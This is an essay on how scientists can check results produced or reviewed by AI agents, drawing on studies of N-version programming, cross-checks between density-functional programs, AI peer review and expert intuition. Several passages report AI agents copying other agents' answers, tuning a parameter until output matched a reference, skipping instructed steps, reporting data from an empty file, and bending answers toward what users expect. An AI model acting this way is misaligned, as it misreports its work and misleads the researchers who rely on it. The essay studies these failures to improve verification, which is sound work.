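AI agents do copy answers. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents analyse the same stock market data. In trial runs, agents found other agents' output and copied it, so the researchers put each agent in a sealed container. Later they showed the agents the five top-rated reports, and the answers moved much closer together, mostly because the agents imitated the reports.

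The person who sets the task can also influence both answers. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents told to hold opposite prior beliefs often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. A request to recompute a result should therefore state the question neutrally and leave out the expected answer. Switching to another AI model isn't enough by itself, since different models can make the same mistake, as they did with Schwartz's log(4π).

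### Choosing the second method

Suppose an agent reports that a trial needs 64 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. A person could check this in several ways:

| Second method | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A cruder approximation | A rule of thumb: 16 divided by the square of the effect | 64 per group |
| A hand calculation | The standard error is √(2/64) = 0.177, so the effect is 2.83 standard errors, which is 0.87 above the threshold of 1.96 | 81% |
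| A simulation | Generate 1,000 trials with an effect of 0.5 and count the significant ones | 80%, give or take 2.5 points |
| A different data source | Earlier trials of the treatment, which (say) found an effect of 0.25 | 29% |

The rule of thumb, the hand calculation and the simulation all assume an effect of 0.5, so they check only the arithmetic. Comparing that figure with the results of the earlier trials checks the assumption itself, and in this example it shows that the planned trial would probably miss the effect.

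A second method can be less precise than the first, but the checker needs to know its error before comparing the results. If a simulation's error is a few percentage points, a simulated 78% agrees with a calculated 80%, but 70% does not. It's usually best to choose a method, even a crude one, that avoids the most doubtful part of the original calculation.

### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, a system runs several separately written programs on the same input and takes the majority's answer. Engineers have long hoped that such programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from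 the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the output with that of a program they trusted. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests, but they did so on 1,255. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on 936. By chance, the two would have failed together less than once on average, but the California program failed on all 323 tests that the Virginia program failed.

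Four of the students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of 0° and forgot that 180° also counts. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had improved after an earlier experiment. Some parts of a problem are probably harder than others, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same parts.

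The experiment counted tests on which several programs were wrong, not tests on which they gave the same wrong answer, so comparing their outputs would still have exposed some of the errors. (Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of describing it inaccurately.)

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents had written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), that circle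 has a radius of 5.05, but a circle of radius 1 is enough to contain them.

Taking the majority answer of three programs reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. Part of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, apparently because at least two programs in each group had made the same mistake.

### Programs that agreed

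Materials scientists often calculate a crystal's properties with density-functional theory, a reformulation of quantum mechanics. The theory is exact in principle, but nobody knows the exact form of one of its terms, so scientists have to choose an approximation for it, called a functional.

In 2016, Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues compared 15 programs that solve the equations of density-functional theory (*Reproducibility in density-functional theory calculations of solids*). They ran 18,602 calculations, using 40 variants on crystals of 71 elements, always with the same functional, PBE. For each crystal, they calculated how the energy changes when the volume shrinks or grows by up to 6%, and measured the typical gap between two programs' energy curves.

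The recent variants mostly agreed to within about 0.001 electronvolts per atom, but some older ones agreed much less closely. Among the programs that treat all electrons explicitly, even the two that differed most gave crystal volumes within 0.38% of each other on average, which is less than the spread between independent experiments.

The programs represent electrons in very different ways, so their agreement is strong evidence that they solve the equations correctly, but not that PBE is right. *Error estimates for solid-state density-functional theory predictions* (Lejaeghere et al., 2012) had already compared PBE with measurements and found that it typically makes volumes about 3.6% too large. That is nearly ten times the 0.38% disagreement between programs, and comparing more programs that use PBE would not reveal this error.

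*How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations* (Bosoni, Beal and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 960 crystals. Most of these are not stable in nature, but that doesn't matter for comparing programs. The paper then used the results of two programs as a reference for improving others. This is useful, but once developers have adjusted a program to match a reference, its agreement with that reference is no longer independent evidence. The agent that tuned α until its curves matched CLASS-PT is an extreme example.

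### The same data and different conclusions

When data come from surveys or patient records, there is often no single correct equation to solve. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, report on a project that took one claim from each of 100 published studies. At least five analysts reanalysed the original data for each claim, using whatever method they thought best. The project collected 504 reanalyses:

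| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Reanalyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% |
| Estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect | 34% |
| Claims that every reanalyst confirmed | 34% |

If each reanalysis had a 74% chance of confirming any claim, all five would confirm only 22% of claims, so the actual 34% is less alarming than it looks. The higher figure suggests that some claims are more robust than others. Claims from experiments held up better than those from observational data. The analysts also knew the original result, which may have biased their answers towards it.

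These disagreements don't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake, because analysts can reasonably differ about which patients to exclude or which variables to control for. But a single reanalysis that agrees with the original is weak evidence that the conclusion is robust. If only 60% of competent analysts would support a claim, a single reanalysis has a 60% chance of supporting it. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that independent runs by AI agents on the same data also often reached opposite conclusions about whether the hypothesis was supported.

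### Tracing a disagreement to its source

When two methods disagree, it makes sense to check first whether they answer the same question. Gao and Xiao asked their agents how trading volume in a large US stock fund had changed from 2015 to 2024. The middle half of the answers spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. The question was ambiguous because volume can be counted in dollars or in shares, and that choice explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread was at most 0.25 points. Both answers were right, since dollar volume is the number of shares times their price, and the fund's price rose by about 11% a year, nearly tripling over the period.

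People also read questions differently. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* describes how sociologists reanalyzed a well-known project in which 29 teams studied the same football data. They found that the teams had interpreted the research question in four different ways.

If both methods address the same question, the next check is to give them the same input and compare their intermediate results. If each analysis has 16 steps, the first comparison comes after step 8. If the results still match there, the cause of the disagreement is in a later step, and if they don't, it is in step 8 or earlier. Four comparisons, each halving the remaining steps, are enough to find the step where the results first differ.

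Removing known differences one at a time also helps. In the 2016 comparison, Lejaeghere and colleagues ran four programs on an osmium crystal with settings as similar as possible. Three agreed almost perfectly, but the fourth differed by about 0.0002 electronvolts per atom, at least partly because it used a different approximation for the effects of relativity on the electrons.

Recomputing a result by a different method can help find an error when no single step looks wrong. Physicists calculate the strength of the electron's magnetism as a sum of thousands of terms, each corresponding to a diagram. For 6,354 of these diagrams, one group got a total of 7.60 ± 0.14 and the physicist Sergey Volkov got 6.82 ± 0.09, a gap of 4.7 standard errors. Volkov then repeated the calculation with a different technique and got 6.86, which suggested that the error was in the group's result.

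*Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment* (Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group found the cause. They split the total into 389 parts and compared each with Volkov's value, after correcting for differences in technique. No part showed a clear discrepancy, but in 98 parts with a similar structure, the group's values were on average about 0.01 too high. That was roughly the uncertainty of a single part, but over 98 parts it added up to more than the whole gap.

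The group recalculated those 98 parts with many more random samples. This lowered 85 of them and brought the total to 6.80 ± 0.13, which agrees with Volkov's result. The error came from the numerical integration, and the formulas were correct. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025) reports the corrected value.

Some disagreements between results are hard to trace to their causes. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 73 teams tested the same claim about immigration and support for welfare policies. The organizers recorded the teams' decisions in great detail, but those decisions explained less than 2.6% of the variation in the results. Disagreements may have been easier to trace for Gao and Xiao because their questions were narrower and their agents tried a smaller range of analyses than people do.

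### When recomputing a part is enough

Recomputing one item by hand will expose an error that affects every item in the same way, such as a wrong unit or a swapped column. Finding errors that affect only some items requires checking a random sample. If a sample of n items contains no errors, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. For example, if an agent has copied 5,000 measurements from published papers and a person finds no mistakes in a random 100 of them, that person can be fairly sure that fewer than 3% of the measurements, or 150, are wrong.

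That may be good enough for a median, which a few wrong values hardly change. But the sample will probably not include the largest value in the table, so a person checking a claim about that value should look it up directly.

Random samples also tend to miss rare and awkward cases. The 200 tests that Knight and Leveson's programs passed could rule out failure rates above about 1.5%, and none of the programs failed that often. But 21 of the 27 contained faults, and a program that fails on 71 tests in a million has a 98.6% chance of passing all 200. A partial recomputation should therefore include some deliberately chosen extremes, such as three points on a line, a patient with no visits or a measurement of exactly zero.

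## Using other AI systems as checkers

AI systems can now run most of the checks described so far, including recomputation, usually faster than people. This is the strongest reason to doubt that scientists still need their own checking skills.

The largest test comes from economics, where several journals require authors to publish a replication package with their data and code. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, used an AI workflow to rerun 4,452 packages from the five leading general journals. It flagged discrepancies with the published results in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). (Schwartz is the physicist who supervised Claude's C-parameter calculation, and he worked on this project as a contractor for Anthropic.) The workflow also tested how fragile the results were in 1,908 articles.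 In about half of them, removing a single unit of data changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. An article reports many estimates, and even a small change in one that is close to zero can exceed 100%, so this result is less alarming than it sounds.

A flagged discrepancy isn't necessarily an error in the article. The workflow may have misinterpreted the code, or a newer software version may give slightly different numbers. *Scaling Reproducibility* describes a similar workflow for political science, which fully reproduced 237 of 251 papers with accessible packages (94%). The two results probably differ so much because the political science workflow compared the estimates in regression tables, whereas a single mismatch in an appendix could put an economics article among the 3,460.

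A number can also be reproducible and wrong. An audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science found substantive coding errors in 26 of them, although 85% of the articles were reproducible (summarized in Torres, 2026, *No. 034* of the newsletter The Hallway Track).

### What AI reviewers find

Other tools read the paper itself. Skorburg (2026), in *Skill Issue*, reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt ran twenty of his own peer-reviewed papers through Refine, a commercial AI review service. Of its 278 comments, 272 identified genuine issues, but Litt called the suggested corrections "slop". They sometimes added a paragraph where one word would have been enough. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged a mistake in five, and all five mistakes were real.

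The American Economic Association announced in August 2026 that it would add AI-assisted technical checks when authors revise their papers. According to Skorburg, about 90% of authors in its pilot wanted Refine to become part of the editorial process.

AI reviews also compare well with human ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared them with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the two researchers could construct. (They also cite a study of 119 medical articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.)

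None of these results measures how many errors the tools missed. Litt could judge the 278 comments he received, but if his papers contained another 300 errors that neither he nor Refine noticed, the figure of 272 out of 278 would be the same. The authors in the pilot could also judge only the comments they received, and their approval shows that they found those comments useful. A tool could therefore miss an important error even if its review is better than a human's.

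### Counting the misses

Measuring how many errors an AI checker misses requires papers with known errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) built such a test for studies that evaluate public policies, in *Verifying the Verifiers*. The best AI models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025 and five in six by February 2026. In July, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% on test items with a single error each.

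This is impressive, but the test covers only errors of the types the researchers listed. Suppose 90 of every 100 real errors are of a listed type, and the model finds 99% of those but only 20% of the other ten. It then misses about nine errors in 100, and the test doesn't cover eight of those nine.

One model's high score in one field may not carry over to another model or field. Torres describes a November 2026 benchmark with 357 deliberate errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers. On this benchmark, the detection rates of three leading models differed by 50 percentage points.

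Errors in economic theory seem to be harder to find. Alexis Akira Toda, an economist at Emory University, gave Gemini, Refine, Claude and ChatGPT four published papers, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), Toda concludes that a competent economist with a leading model can do better than current peer review, but that AI can't yet refute a theory on its own. Toda warns that someone who only skimmed the transcripts might wrongly think the strongest model would have found the errors unaided. An Economist article quoted in Cowen's *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (2026) gives Toda's main finding as that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but doesn't reliably replace the judgment needed to locate it. Four papers are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

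AI checks seem to be removing some errors before papers appear. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now run drafts through an AI model before posting them. Among 656 mathematics papers from before August 2026, 5.95% had a counterexample to a central claim that would need reworking. Among 137 papers from August and September, the share was 1.46%, or only two papers. About eight would have been expected at the old rate, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. But authors who check their drafts with AI remove the errors that AI can find, so the remaining errors may increasingly be ones it overlooks.

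### Who sorts the flags

AI reviewers can produce more comments than anyone has time to judge. In the exercise that Cowen's excerpt describes, Refine reviewed 100 papers that top economics journals had accepted in 2026, and a human reviewer looked over the serious errors. The exercise flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. If each of those ten papers had just one, a reader would go through more than 400 comments, on average, for each grave error.

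Some of the errors that AI checkers flag are not errors. In November 2026 a post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that human experts quickly recognized many of these as the AI's own mistakes. The first item on the list concerned a 2015 paper about the amount of heavy elements in galaxies. According to the AI's output, the paper's simulations matched observations only because the researchers had mixed different calibrations. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, thought the claim of a match was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. He noted that the AI's correction relied too much on one calibration that the field generally avoids.

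This differs sharply from Litt's 2%, perhaps partly because of the subject. A proof either has a gap or doesn't, and an author who knows the proof can usually tell. Judging a complaint about whether simulations "match" observations requires knowing what astronomers accept as a match. Durrett doesn't say what share of the 872 flags were wrong, so the two false-alarm rates can't be compared directly.

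### Asking the same model thirty times

Using several AI checkers is a good way to deal with errors by any one of them if they err independently. But Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that even programs written by different people tend to fail on the same inputs.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this for rough estimates of size. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions whose answers one can only estimate. They measured each error as a power of ten, so an answer 100 times too small has an error of −2, and split it into three parts:

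$$\log_{10}\frac{\text{estimate}}{\text{truth}} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c_j is the additional error it makes every time on question j, and u_jk is the residual, which varies from one answer to the next. The item-level error, μ + c_j, is the same in every answer the model gives to question j.

In a made-up example, the right answer is 10 million and a model's thirty answers lie mostly between 50,000 and 200,000. Averaging them gives about 100,000. This removes the roughly twofold scatter, but the result is still 100 times too small.

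The real models behaved much like this. Differences between questions in the item-level error accounted for a median of 90.6% of the variance, so teams of thirty copies reduced a single copy's error by a median of only 1.7%, and by 5.4% at best. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, teams would have reduced it by 74–79%. Another way to express this is to ask how many fully independent answers thirty copies are worth:

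$$\frac{30}{1 + 29 \times 0.906} = 1.1$$

Debate made the copies agree with each other far more, but left them almost as wrong as before. When they saw each other's answers and revised their own over two further rounds, the spread within a team fell by 93%, while the item-level component fell by less than 1%. Revising an answer without seeing any others helped about as much.

Using different models helped a little. Teams of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of those models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, perhaps because they had learned from similar texts. Mistakes in the answer key explained only a small part of this tendency.

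These were small models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off their extended reasoning. Even the best model came within about a factor of three of the correct answer on only 34% of the questions. Current leading models are much more accurate. Finding errors in a paper also differs from estimating a number, because one correct objection is enough and doesn't need to be averaged with others. Asking a model to search a paper several times can therefore turn up new errors, even if repeating an estimate achieves almost nothing.

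### Shared errors among larger models

Larger models share errors too, as Claude, GPT and Gemini did with Schwartz's log(4π). Fortuna and Bertalanič cite two 2025 studies, by Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues, which found that different language models make correlated errors, and that the correlation is stronger for more capable models. In one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

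A second AI checker is much less useful if it misses many of the same errors as the first, even if both models are good. If two models each miss 5% of the errors in a paper and half of those misses are shared, both miss 2.5% of the errors, ten times as many as if their misses were independent.

Agreement between two AI runs is not always independent confirmation. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes two AI runs that worked separately on a problem in economic theory, with different framings, and derived the same central formula. The paper points out that both runs used Claude Opus 4.8 and could share its biases, so they don't count as two independent results.

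### Saving expert time

Giving people an AI assistant doesn't guarantee better checking. In an experiment with 288 researchers, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that AI assistance gave no measurable advantage in checking published social science, and that people who had it detected fewer major errors. The AI models were older, but the result suggests that how the work is divided between people and AI matters.

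*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for cases where AI produces many candidate solutions, most of them wrong, and experts can read only a few. The procedure is designed to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while losing at most about 5% of the correct ones. An AI "proposer" reads the whole solution, splits it in two, splits the halves again, and looks for errors in every piece. An AI "validator" then decides whether each suspected error is imaginary, minor or serious. The procedure rejects any solution with at least one serious error, and experts read the rest.

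The procedure relies on the same observation as Toda's, that it is easier to judge a suspected error than to find one. One model's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.90 when it judged specific suspected errors instead of whole solutions. Asking it to vote repeatedly on whole solutions helped at first, but the benefit levelled off.

On average, the procedure reduced the number of wrong solutions that experts had to read by 46% compared with voting, and by 57% after Nie and colleagues trained the validator. The table shows what their results for one model would mean if 5% of solutions were correct and the filter lost 5% of those:

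| Filter | Solutions read per correct one, competition problems | Solutions read per correct one, research problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Repeated votes | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| Proposer and validator | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| The same with a trained validator | 3.1 | 8.5 |

Nie and colleagues used weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the AI. They also ran the procedure on 11 OpenAI preprints, and in each one they found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed. This suggests that a better search can uncover errors that other AI systems miss.

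Using AI checkers saves experts a lot of time but makes their remaining work harder. Even with the trained validator, 38% of the wrong solutions to research problems still reached the experts, and the AI had overlooked or discounted the errors in these. An expert who can only judge errors that someone else points out would be little help with such solutions.

### Deciding what the check was about

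The other design concerns the meaning of a claim. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, have an AI system translate each claim separately for several tools, such as a proof assistant and a program for symbolic algebra. A second stage audits whether each translation says what the author meant. A person makes decisions at four points:

1. Before the run, the person states the claims and what would count as confirming them.
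2. After the tools have run, the person reviews how the AI interpreted anything ambiguous.
3. After the audit, the person decides what to do about each mismatch between a claim and its translation.
4. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts.

One example is the claim that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e ≈ 0.3679, so the claim is true only if 0.37 is a rounded value. The system tested both readings in Lean, disproving the exact one and proving the rounded one, but only the author can say which was intended.

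The design directs human attention to claims that are ambiguous or on which the tools disagree. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge its main weakness, which is that a claim every tool misreads in the same way "will look clean", and only a person who knows what it was supposed to mean will notice the error. This could easily happen in their own version, because one AI model writes both the audit and the translations for all the tools. They haven't measured how many mismatches the design catches or how much time it takes, and they didn't run the audit on their example.

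*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) divides the work similarly for science outside mathematics. An AI agent proposes the assumptions, a person approves or rejects them, and Lean checks that the conclusion follows. In four simple tasks, such as predicting how fast coffee cools, the proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, and the person had to read 16 to 97 of those lines. If the person approves a bad assumption about how the cup loses heat, the prediction can be wrong even though the proof is valid. Medvedev and colleagues therefore expect researchers to need "solid world models" as well as fluency in a formal language such as Lean.

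### The skills that remain necessary

AI checkers can take over much of the work of looking for slips, including rerunning code, redoing algebra, comparing the numbers in the text with those in the tables, and checking whether a cited source supports a sentence. Skorburg, a philosopher, had summarized a preprint correctly as far as he knew, but an AI audit found that the preprint's authors had since added controls that undermined his interpretation. Few people would reread every source to catch such a change, and there is little reason to require it.

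Even with an AI checker, someone has to know what the result was supposed to show, which assumptions are reasonable, and whether a flagged problem is serious in that field. These skills overlap with those needed for the checks in earlier sections. If an AI reviewer reports a sign error in a formula, a person who can try a limiting case can quickly check the formula instead of having to trust either the author or the reviewer. A person's rough estimate, made before seeing any AI answer, is also valuable because it is less likely to share the models' errors, even if it is less precise.

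The skill needed to use an AI checker depends on what is at stake. A scientist improving a draft risks little by accepting or ignoring an AI reviewer's comments, and will benefit from them even without being able to judge each one. But before anyone relies on a result for a treatment or an expensive experiment, someone should be able to look for errors that no AI system has flagged. That ability may weaken as AI checkers improve and people search for errors less often.

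## When an expert's sense that something is wrong can be trusted

People often find an unflagged error because a result feels wrong before they can say why. Schwartz found a real error after doubting an odd ln 3, but he at first missed the error in the central formula because the formula looked natural. Psychologists have studied when such feelings are reliable, mostly in professions other than science.

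### Two psychologists who expected to disagree

Gary Klein studied fire crew commanders, who have to decide under time pressure. They usually considered only one course of action, imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work, and acted. Over more than ten years of fighting fires, they had learned to notice, for example, when a house was about to collapse.

Daniel Kahneman started from his own failure at assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but figures from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. Even after learning this, he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

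The two spent several years comparing their views and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), treat intuition as recognition, in which something in a situation matches a pattern in memory. An intuition can then be skilled only under two conditions:

1. The environment has regular cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next, even if the expert can't name them.
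2. The person has practised with those cues for a long time and received quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers identified the cues by asking the nurses about particular cases. Some cues were not in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Predicting the price of a single stock fails the first condition, because if public information contained a reliable cue, the price would already reflect it.

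People's confidence is weak evidence that the conditions hold. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, not on its quality. This is a particular problem with a finished paper. If the abstract, a table and a figure all use the same wrong number, the reader takes their agreement as confirmation.

Klein accepted that experienced professionals can have compelling intuitions that aren't based on skill, and that simple formulas sometimes beat them. Kahneman accepted that most intuitive judgments succeed, and that experts who lose to a formula aren't necessarily inept. In 136 studies that compared the two, mostly in psychology and medicine, formulas did better in 63 and people in only 8. But the cues in those tasks were generally weak, and formulas use weak cues more consistently than people do. Klein and Kahneman still differed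 on how often intuition fails. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus that expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

### Settings that teach the wrong lesson

Practice can also teach people the wrong thing. In the early 20th century, a physician in a New York hospital was known for recognizing typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions always came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called settings like this, where feedback is misleading or missing, "wicked", and those where it is accurate and plentiful "kind".

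*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the cases people learned from with the cases they must now judge. In a kind environment, these match apart from random differences. In one example of a wicked environment, where they don't match, a manager hires only applicants with high test scores and so never sees how the others would have performed. Similarly, a scientist who investigates only the results that look wrong misses errors in the results that look right, so the scientist's judgment seems better than it is.

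The match can also fail without anyone noticing. In another version of the example, the local university lowers its standards and the best candidates stop applying, but the manager keeps using the old rule.

### From a familiar instrument to a new theory

Suppose a technician runs the same chromatograph (an instrument that separates the chemicals in a mixture) every day. When a peak has an odd tail, the technician replaces a worn part, runs a standard mixture, and learns within an hour whether the tail has gone. Two such episodes a week provide about 100 lessons a year. If this technician says that today's run looks wrong, colleagues should probably stop and look, even if the technician can't give a reason.

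A theorist who judges new theories may see five serious ones a year, and a decisive experiment can take decades. Theories that the theorist helped to reject may never be tested. After 20 years, the theorist may have clear feedback on only a handful of cases, none much like another. A feeling that a new theory is wrong can still reflect real knowledge, such as a memory of a similar theory that failed, but the theorist needs to turn the feeling into an argument.

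Most judgments in science fall somewhere between these two. The entries below are rough guesses:

| Judgment | Are there regular cues? | When does the scientist find out? |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar instrument is misbehaving | Yes | Within hours |
| A formula of a familiar type is wrong | Yes | Within minutes, if someone tests it |
| A sample is contaminated | Usually | Within days, after a control measurement |
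| A study won't replicate | Some | Years later, if anyone repeats it |
| A manuscript has a serious flaw | Yes | Seldom |
| A new theory is mistaken | Few | After decades, or never |

Researchers who bet on whether studies would replicate did well, even though they can't have had much feedback on such judgments. They had time to look at sample sizes and p-values, and the market pooled many opinions. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to judgments that come to mind without such reasoning, so this result doesn't contradict them.

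A 1992 review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein summarize, found real expertise among physicists, astronomers and mathematicians, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and clinical psychologists. But people can be experts in one part of their job and not in another. Auditors may judge "hard" data such as unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud much less well. Similarly, a chemist whose doubts about spectra are usually right may have no particular skill at spotting invented data.

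Experts' intuition is known to be weak in statistics. In a 1971 study, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written textbooks, how large a sample they would use in various situations. The experts chose poorly when they followed their intuition, even though they knew the relevant rules. It's therefore better to settle doubts about sample size by calculation.

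### What reviewers miss

Peer review often fails the second condition, because reviewers seldom learn what they overlooked. In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the BMJ, a medical journal, and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish. They sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 responded. The median reviewer found two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

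Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger experiment in which they sent 607 BMJ reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper. On average they found 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of the errors. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper had little effect.

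These counts may understate what reviewers noticed. One reviewer, apparently from Godlee's experiment, wrote to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more. But unreported errors can't fully explain the low counts. In the experiment by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, although they had more reason to list everything the authors should fix. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection reported the most commonly caught error, a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

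A favourable review is weak evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose a paper has a 50% chance of containing one major error, and its reviewer would catch such an error 29% of the time and never raises false alarms. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance of an error falls only to 42%.

The experiments measured what reviewers missed, so they don't show how often reviewers' objections were right. They give more reason to distrust the feeling that a paper is fine than the feeling that something is wrong with it. Kahneman and Klein similarly distinguish between an expert noticing an anomaly, which is a response to a broken pattern in the outside world, and people judging by introspection which of their intuitions are sound, which they have little ability to do.

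Training reviewers hasn't helped much in other studies either. Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and found that training may slightly improve the detection of errors. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites evidence that reviewers' performance declines over time. We would expect this if reviewers don't get feedback on their everyday work, because a short course can't change that.

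### When a machine did the work

Even real experience may not fit the case at hand. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The firefighters had never had a chance to learn how such a building behaves. An expert who learned to judge work by students and colleagues is in a somewhat similar position when judging work by an AI agent.

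AI-produced results lack some of the familiar cues to an error, such as clumsy notation or a hesitant sentence at a doubtful step. *Recalibrating academic expertise in the age of generative AI* (Lin and Sohail, 2026) cites evidence that users overestimate language models' accuracy and are swayed by the length of an explanation.

People may also remove cues that the model leaves. When Trehan and Chopra had AI agents produce a machine learning paper, they worked with Claude to tone down its overoptimistic claims. This made the paper more accurate, but it also weakened a cue that reviewers look for. An experimental conference for AI-written research accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including this paper. The human reviewer called it technically sound and rated it a borderline accept, and one of the three AI reviewers found no significant weaknesses. Nobody had planted errors in the paper, so this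 doesn't show that the reviewers missed any. But the agents had lost track of earlier decisions and ignored instructions during the project, which a reader of the finished paper could hardly have known.

AI agents also make mistakes on steps a student would get right. A student who gets a difficult derivation right has usually opened the right file, so a supervisor can concentrate on the difficult steps. An agent may do the difficult part well and then report 2,400 rows from an empty file. Trehan and Chopra told an agent to search for the newest version of a software library, but it skipped the search and installed an old version from memory. When it had to load a dataset with nonstandard field names, it used the standard ones. Hogarth and colleagues note that people often assume new cases match the ones they learned from. An expert used to supervising students may therefore keep checking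 the difficult steps and overlook the easy ones.

Models are also replaced before people can learn what errors they tend to make. Trehan and Chopra's agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. When their paper appeared in January 2026, Schwartz had already used Opus 4.5 for his calculation, and by November people were checking papers with Opus 5.5. Someone who had learned where Opus 4.1 tended to go wrong could not assume that the newer models would go wrong in the same places.

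### Whether experts can learn new cues

Experts may be able to learn new cues for AI-made work. Lin and Sohail argue that skill in judging AI output grows with practice, much as it does in music or sport, and that skilled users reliably catch errors that less experienced users miss. They don't test this in an experiment, and the comparison holds only if people find out about their mistakes. A musician hears a wrong note immediately, but a scientist who accepts an agent's wrong number may never learn that it was wrong.

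They are probably right about part of it. Many useful cues come from the subject rather than the author. A block on a vertical ramp must fall freely no matter who derived the formula, and a new AI model doesn't change that. AI can also speed up feedback, because an agent can run many checks within minutes and a scientist can settle many doubts the day they arise. Someone who does this regularly could learn from far more cases in a year than was practical before.

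But this feedback can mislead people, as it did the typhoid doctor, because an agent's answer can depend on what it is told to expect. If a scientist tells an agent that the third term looks wrong, the agent may change that term even if it was correct, and the scientist will conclude that the hunch was right. It's safer to ask for a specific check without mentioning the suspicion, or to do the check by hand.

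### Keeping a record of hunches

Scientists can find out how good their hunches are by keeping a record:

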